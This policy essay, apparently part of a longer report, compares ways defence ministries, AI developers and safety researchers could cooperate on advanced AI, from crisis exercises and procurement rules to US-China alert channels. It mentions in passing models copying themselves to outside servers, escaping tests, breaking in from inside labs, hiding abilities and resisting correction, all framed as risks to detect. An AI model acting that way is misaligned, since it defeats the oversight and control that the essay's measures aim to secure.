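In a joint exercise, officials, officers, developers' staff and safety researchers work through an invented crisis in stages. The organisers might announce that a model has copied itself to unknown servers, then that the developer's lawyers have told its engineers to stop talking, then that a foreign government has put its missile forces on alert. Players may use only the powers and phone numbers they have in real life. The exercise is useful mainly because it reveals problems, such as a duty officer being unable to reach anyone at the developer on a Sunday.

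RAND has run exercises in which players act as the US National Security Council while AI agents of unknown origin attack American infrastructure. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and they had no quick way to find out who was responsible.

Developers had a bigger part in a four-hour exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and from companies including OpenAI and Palantir. The scenario was a cyberattack on an AI system and did not involve AGI. CISA used this exercise and a second one that autumn to develop a voluntary guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such attacks.

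An exercise needs the consent of an agency head and of at least one developer, which must send someone senior enough to make decisions. Company lawyers will want a promise that regulators won't use employees' statements against them. A failed exercise can easily look like a success if participants enjoy it, even though no plans change afterwards. The designer's assumptions can also decide the outcome, since players who start the game in a race with China will probably race. It would help if the organisers recorded beforehand which plans they were testing, and a named official reported six months later on which ones had changed.

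### Lending people and getting them clearances

A defence body that cannot match a safety researcher's salary may still be able to take her on loan. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for two years, with the option of two more. It doesn't cover ordinary companies, so it suits a university researcher better than one at OpenAI. Getting her a security clearance takes longer than arranging the loan. An agency has to sponsor her, and investigators look into her finances, travel and foreign contacts. Someone with close collaborators in Beijing may well fail.

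The best public example avoided much of this problem. In April 2024 specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude would help someone to build one. The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs at a low enough level of secrecy for Anthropic's staff to read, and the company used it to build a filter. In a trial on several hundred invented prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms, but in real use it flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. This is encouraging for a ministry with few cleared staff, because one person who can write a good unclassified summary may help as much as a dozen extra security clearances.

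It worked because the NNSA already knew the signs of danger. Nobody has a comparable list of signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Officials would need to learn about this problem from safety researchers, which is the main reason to bring those researchers inside.

The agency, the researcher and her employer all have to agree to the secondment, and they should settle at the start what she may publish when she leaves. Otherwise she can advise the agency but no longer her colleagues elsewhere. The secondment also fails if the agency gives her no say in any decision, or if she hopes to work next for a developer she is supposed to assess.

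### Paying for alignment and reliability research

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, usually sets a hard problem, pays several teams to work on it for a few years, and pays another team to attack what they build. From 2019 to 2024 it ran a programme like this on how to stop an enemy from fooling AI, for example with a carefully printed sticker on a lorry that makes a vision system see something else. Teams from IBM, Google and several universities and research firms produced open software for attacking and defending such systems, and DARPA handed the tools to the office that is now the Super Intelligence Office.

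The tools are useful, but they have not solved the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how a leading power could reassure its rivals, still lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem. Such partial progress is normal for five years of research, which is a reason to doubt that a new grant programme will produce aligned superintelligence by 2028.

An agency director can start a programme like this if the legislature funds it and researchers accept the money. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would refuse it. Their worry that military funding steers research applies here, because reliability and alignment overlap only partly. Making a targeting system that stickers cannot fool improves reliability, but it reveals little about whether a much more capable system would accept correction. If the agency requests only reliability research, that is all it will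 get. Safety researchers could ask the agency to reserve part of the budget for work on detecting deception and stopping systems that resist, and to guarantee in writing their right to publish.

### Protecting developers from theft and sabotage

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, gets the product of an enormous investment without paying for it. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. A saboteur might instead corrupt the training data so that the model fails later.

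Under section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, the NSA's AI Security Center must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). No guidance under the section appears to be public yet. It may resemble *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the centre published in April 2024 with agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. That document advised organisations to keep model weights in isolated, hardened storage and to monitor requests for access to them. The advice was sensible, but no developer had to follow it, and nobody has measured whether it prevented a theft.

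Written advice also cannot provide all the help that developers may need. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most determined operations of the strongest states. It argues that companies could not reach the highest level without help from the national security community. That help would have to include, for example, warnings drawn from secret intelligence and tests of the defences by trained intruders.

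Section 1513 of the same act has more force. It requires security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts, and Kraus reports that these will become requirements in all relevant contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says it advocated for this section. According to ARI, the standards will cover tampering, theft, supply chains, the workforce and incident reporting, and will also take account of the risk of slowing progress. However, a contract binds only a supplier. While Anthropic remains excluded from defence work, the Pentagon has no contract through which to require better security from the company with the strongest model on sale.

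Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since theft would do them great harm. They will be less keen on rules that stop them from hiring foreign engineers. Safety researchers should be wary of tight security, because a laboratory sealed against spies may also keep out METR. The break-ins of 2026 came from models on the inside, so a system that looks only for intruders would miss them. Supporters of MAIM have a more basic objection to such security, because well-protected projects are harder to sabotage.

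### Making safety evidence a condition of purchase

A large customer can refuse to buy until the seller shows how a system behaves. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the United States Congress came close to requiring the Pentagon to do this. Congress ordered a team under the head of what is now the Super Intelligence Office to write one framework for assessing every model the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, how developers should document their models, test procedures and ethical rules. It must also let the Pentagon reuse tests by other agencies, so a civilian body such as CAISI could do some of the testing.

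The schedule is slow for a field that changes every month. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team and has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. It must then assess all its major systems by 1 January 2028 and brief Congress within 30 days of each step. The team closes at the end of 2030, after another part of the department takes over its duties.

The definition of a major system leaves a large gap because it excludes tools with few users, however deadly they might be. A system counts only if it affects important information systems, supports military operations or the running of the department, and is used by at least 500 people in the department each year. A chatbot that helps 20,000 clerks write letters could qualify, but a tool that recommends targets to 40 staff officers would not. The team's guidelines for new models could still cover the targeting tool, but the law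 wouldn't require anyone to assess it by 2028.

The law also doesn't forbid the Pentagon to buy a model that does badly in evaluations. It calls for guidelines on evaluating models before the department uses them and a process for approving each use. To make the evidence binding, officials would have to write it into contracts, perhaps the kind of revisable agreement that Bowne recommends. The FedRAMP programme, which the framework must include, is an example of how this can work. It has checked the security of cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. A company that passes can sell to many agencies without repeating the whole process, so it has a good commercial reason to submit.

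ARI says that it "helped ensure this provision survived conference", the negotiation in which the House and Senate settle on one text, but doesn't describe what it did. If this is right, a small advocacy group achieved more than most open letters have by helping to protect a rule that now applies to the largest defence organisation in the world.

Keeping the text was probably easier than getting the Pentagon to apply it well. Hegseth's strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows AI down, and Kraus suspects that the framework may turn out to be less about safety than its wording suggests. The strategy's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release would leave little time for testing. Suppose testers need 3,000 runs to look for one rare fault. If each run takes 10 minutes, 50 copies of the model can finish them all in 10 hours. But if a person needs 15 minutes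 to read each record, five reviewers working 40-hour weeks would take nearly four weeks, and the 30 days would run out before anyone had fixed the fault. Other AI systems could read most of the records, if the testers trusted them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Confidence-building measures make rivals less likely to misread each other without requiring either to give up a weapon. The United States and China began to discuss such measures for AI in 2026. President Trump and President Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start talks, and the September round was to be the first dialogue on AI under this administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought attending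 was in Washington's own interest because the talks could give it useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, though *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles. During Xi's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later said the two sides would share testing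 methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than President Biden and Xi did in 2024, when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's account, which doesn't mention whether the dialogue held its formal November round. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The presidents should meet again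 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The alert channel has similar gaps. Public statements don't say who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. An AI channel could fail in the same way unless both sides test it regularly with harmless messages. They also need to agree on what counts as an incident. If an American model escaped from a test and reached a Chinese power company, a quick message could prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the message would also admit fault, and a government that expected to be punished for that might stay silent.

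Unofficial talks can prepare some of these answers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. In October 2026 experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discussed how to make the official dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). People at such meetings can suggest a threshold for an alert without committing their governments to it, but they can't ensure that anyone will answer the telephone.

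### How a leading country could show restraint

An alert channel deals with accidents but doesn't address the fear behind MAIM that a country with superintelligence would use it to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't. They define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that lets a country get its way everywhere, indefinitely, and "trampling" as using that lead to end another state's existence. Restraint means that the leader might be able to trample its rivals but wouldn't. They don't assume that such an advantage is possible, because a rival that merely believes it is possible might start a war.

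Anyone can promise restraint, so the rival will ask what the leader would lose by breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain *V* from trampling the rival and lose *m* in reputation if it broke its word. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 30, the leader still gains 70 by breaking it.

Spending money in advance to prove good faith doesn't help. After paying 30, the leader ends up with 100 − 30 = 70 if it tramples and −30 if it holds back. It loses the 30 either way, so the payment doesn't affect its choice. An aggressive leader would gladly pay it to buy time, so in Patell and Guest's basic model the rival cannot learn from the payment which kind of government it faces.

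Two features of advanced AI make this harder. The gain from dominance could be so great that any penalty agreed today would look trivial later, and a country strong enough to dominate everyone would have little reason to care about its reputation abroad. A president who sincerely promises restraint may also leave office, or think differently once overwhelming power is within reach.

Patell and Guest's boldest ideas limit what the leader could do or put something valuable at risk. The United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Weapons could also have built-in locks that let them fire only after an enemy attack. The locks would work only if neither side could trick the sensors, and they would reassure nobody if the leader kept other weapons without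 locks. Patell and Guest admit that such measures are far outside normal policy and that an American government would be very unlikely to accept them now.

Some of the milder proposals need only ordinary laws and orders. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and stop the Pentagon from hiding AI weapons programmes from most of the responsible committees. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. The Pentagon could have its AI Futures Steering Committee renounce first strikes with AI-based weapons. One danger is that new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that the weapons are about to appear.

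Weak reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader trampled it and 20 in a war that was certain to prevent this. It therefore attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader would then get one, and an 80% chance that the leader would use it. Multiplying these gives 24%, so the rival attacks. If new laws and years of steady diplomacy reduce the last figure to 60%, the product is 18% and the rival waits, even though it still thinks a leader with a decisive advantage would probably use it.

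Patell and Guest treat restraint as one option to weigh against others, such as keeping a balance of AI power. That seems right, but the Pentagon would find it hard to say because it has promised superiority in every domain.

### What arms control needs from AI researchers

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz work at an American national laboratory with a long record in nuclear monitoring. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that diplomats cannot control military AI because nobody can yet give them anything reliable to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. An inspector with a copy of a military AI model has no equivalent measurement, because methods for reading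 a model's internal workings are still too immature to convince every expert.

They also cite simulations in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five showed some escalation, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are now very old, and a simulated nuclear strike has no consequences for the model, so we can learn little from the results about the AI that armed forces use today. But the results do show why a promise between two governments may not be enough if each relies on a system that neither can predict.

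Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop ways to verify what a military system can do, to study how agents from hostile countries might cooperate, and to measure the gradual loss of human control. They suggest limiting compute for military AI only, which would intrude less on civilian business than MIRI's draft. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, since nobody has shown that more compute makes a military system more dangerous. An inspector would also have trouble telling a military training run from a civilian one, especially when the Pentagon buys the same models as civilian customers.

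Their most surprising suggestion is that each country should insist that its enemy keep people in charge. An American general might prefer that China rely on an officer who can doubt a warning rather than on a machine that acts on it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of five incoming American missiles was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellite warning system. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement follows the same reasoning.

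Fujimoto and Benz present the opposing arguments fairly. Openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some scholars think that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal inspection system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons. Software is even harder to inspect. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as an interim step.

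Researchers are well placed to invent the tests, but describing them as leaders would overstate their role, because only governments can open a military site or sign an agreement. A limit announced by scientists helps nobody if inspectors cannot check it. A good, small first project would be for American and Chinese researchers to agree on how to describe an AI incident so that both sides could understand it within an hour.

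### Comparing the six

| Form | Who acts | Legal power | Trigger | How to tell whether it worked | Useful if superintelligence is near or far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises | A ministry and a developer | Already exists | A date in the calendar | Officials change their plans afterwards | Both |
| Secondments and clearances | An agency, a researcher and her employer | Already exists | A gap in the agency's knowledge | Her advice changes a decision | Far; near only for people with clearances |
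| Research funding | A defence research agency | Exists if the legislature pays | A call for proposals | Independent attackers cannot defeat the result | Mostly far |
| Protection from theft and sabotage | The NSA and developers | Guidance under section 6601, contract terms under section 1513 | A model valuable enough for a state to steal | Hired intruders cannot reach the weights | Both |
| Safety evidence before purchase | The Pentagon | Section 1533, plus contract terms | A purchase or a major update | Systems that fail stay out of service | Mostly far |
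| Confidence-building measures | Rival governments | Leaders can agree on most of them; some need new laws | An incident that meets an agreed definition | The other side answers test messages | Both, starting with the alert channel |

A measure can have a clear trigger without being important. Exercises score well partly because they require little of anyone. Confidence-building measures score worst because there is no public definition of an incident, yet a single well-timed message might prevent a war. Having developers submit safety evidence would improve the AI that soldiers use every day, but it wouldn't cover a superintelligence that a developer kept to itself.

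### One ministry's choice

A hypothetical defence ministry in a country without a frontier developer has six people to work on cooperation over advanced AI for one year, or 72 person-months. Management and unplanned work take 12 of these, leaving 60. All six forms of cooperation would take 120, so the ministry must choose among them, and its choice depends on which of the four proposals for superintelligence its government supports.

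| Form | Person-months | Halt | Deterrence by sabotage | Getting there first | Several outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises | 10 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Secondments | 15 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research funding | 25 | Yes | | | |
| Protection | 25 | | | Yes | |
| Safety evidence | 20 | | | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence-building | 25 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 45 |

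A government that wants to halt the development of superintelligence would pay its universities to build tools for verifying a halt, and would offer those tools to both superpowers through unofficial talks. It would also run an exercise to rehearse the discovery of a hidden data centre, since someone would have to find the chips and decide whom to tell.

If the government expects rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage, it spends most on channels for explaining an accident or calming a crisis, since it can't make the threat itself but may be close to the target. It might also offer to host chips as a pledge of American restraint. It lends staff to an ally's intelligence service to learn how to judge whether a developer has automated its research, but does not help the ally harden its laboratories.

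A government that wants its ally to develop superintelligence first makes the opposite choice about security. Its defence ministry protects its own data centres and suppliers, because the ally will share its best models only with partners that can keep them secure. The ministry also expects to buy a lot of AI quickly, so it needs safety evidence more urgently. It lends staff to the ally's testers in the hope of getting early warning and some influence.

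The ministry prepares for several outcomes by taking only measures that are worthwhile whichever one occurs. It runs an exercise, borrows one or two safety researchers and sets conditions for what it buys. It reserves the other 15 person-months for filling gaps found in the exercise.

A minister who hasn't decided between the proposals could start with the exercise and the secondments, at a cost of 25. The remaining 35 would still pay for everything listed for deterrence or for preparing. A government that later chose a halt would have to drop either the research or the talks, and one that chose to help its ally win would have to drop either protection or safety evidence. The clearances are the part most likely to go wrong. If they took 18 months, as Anthropic's facility clearance did, the seconded researchers would have to spend the year on unclassified work, perhaps with a civilian institute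 such as Britain's, and brief the ministry on what they learned.
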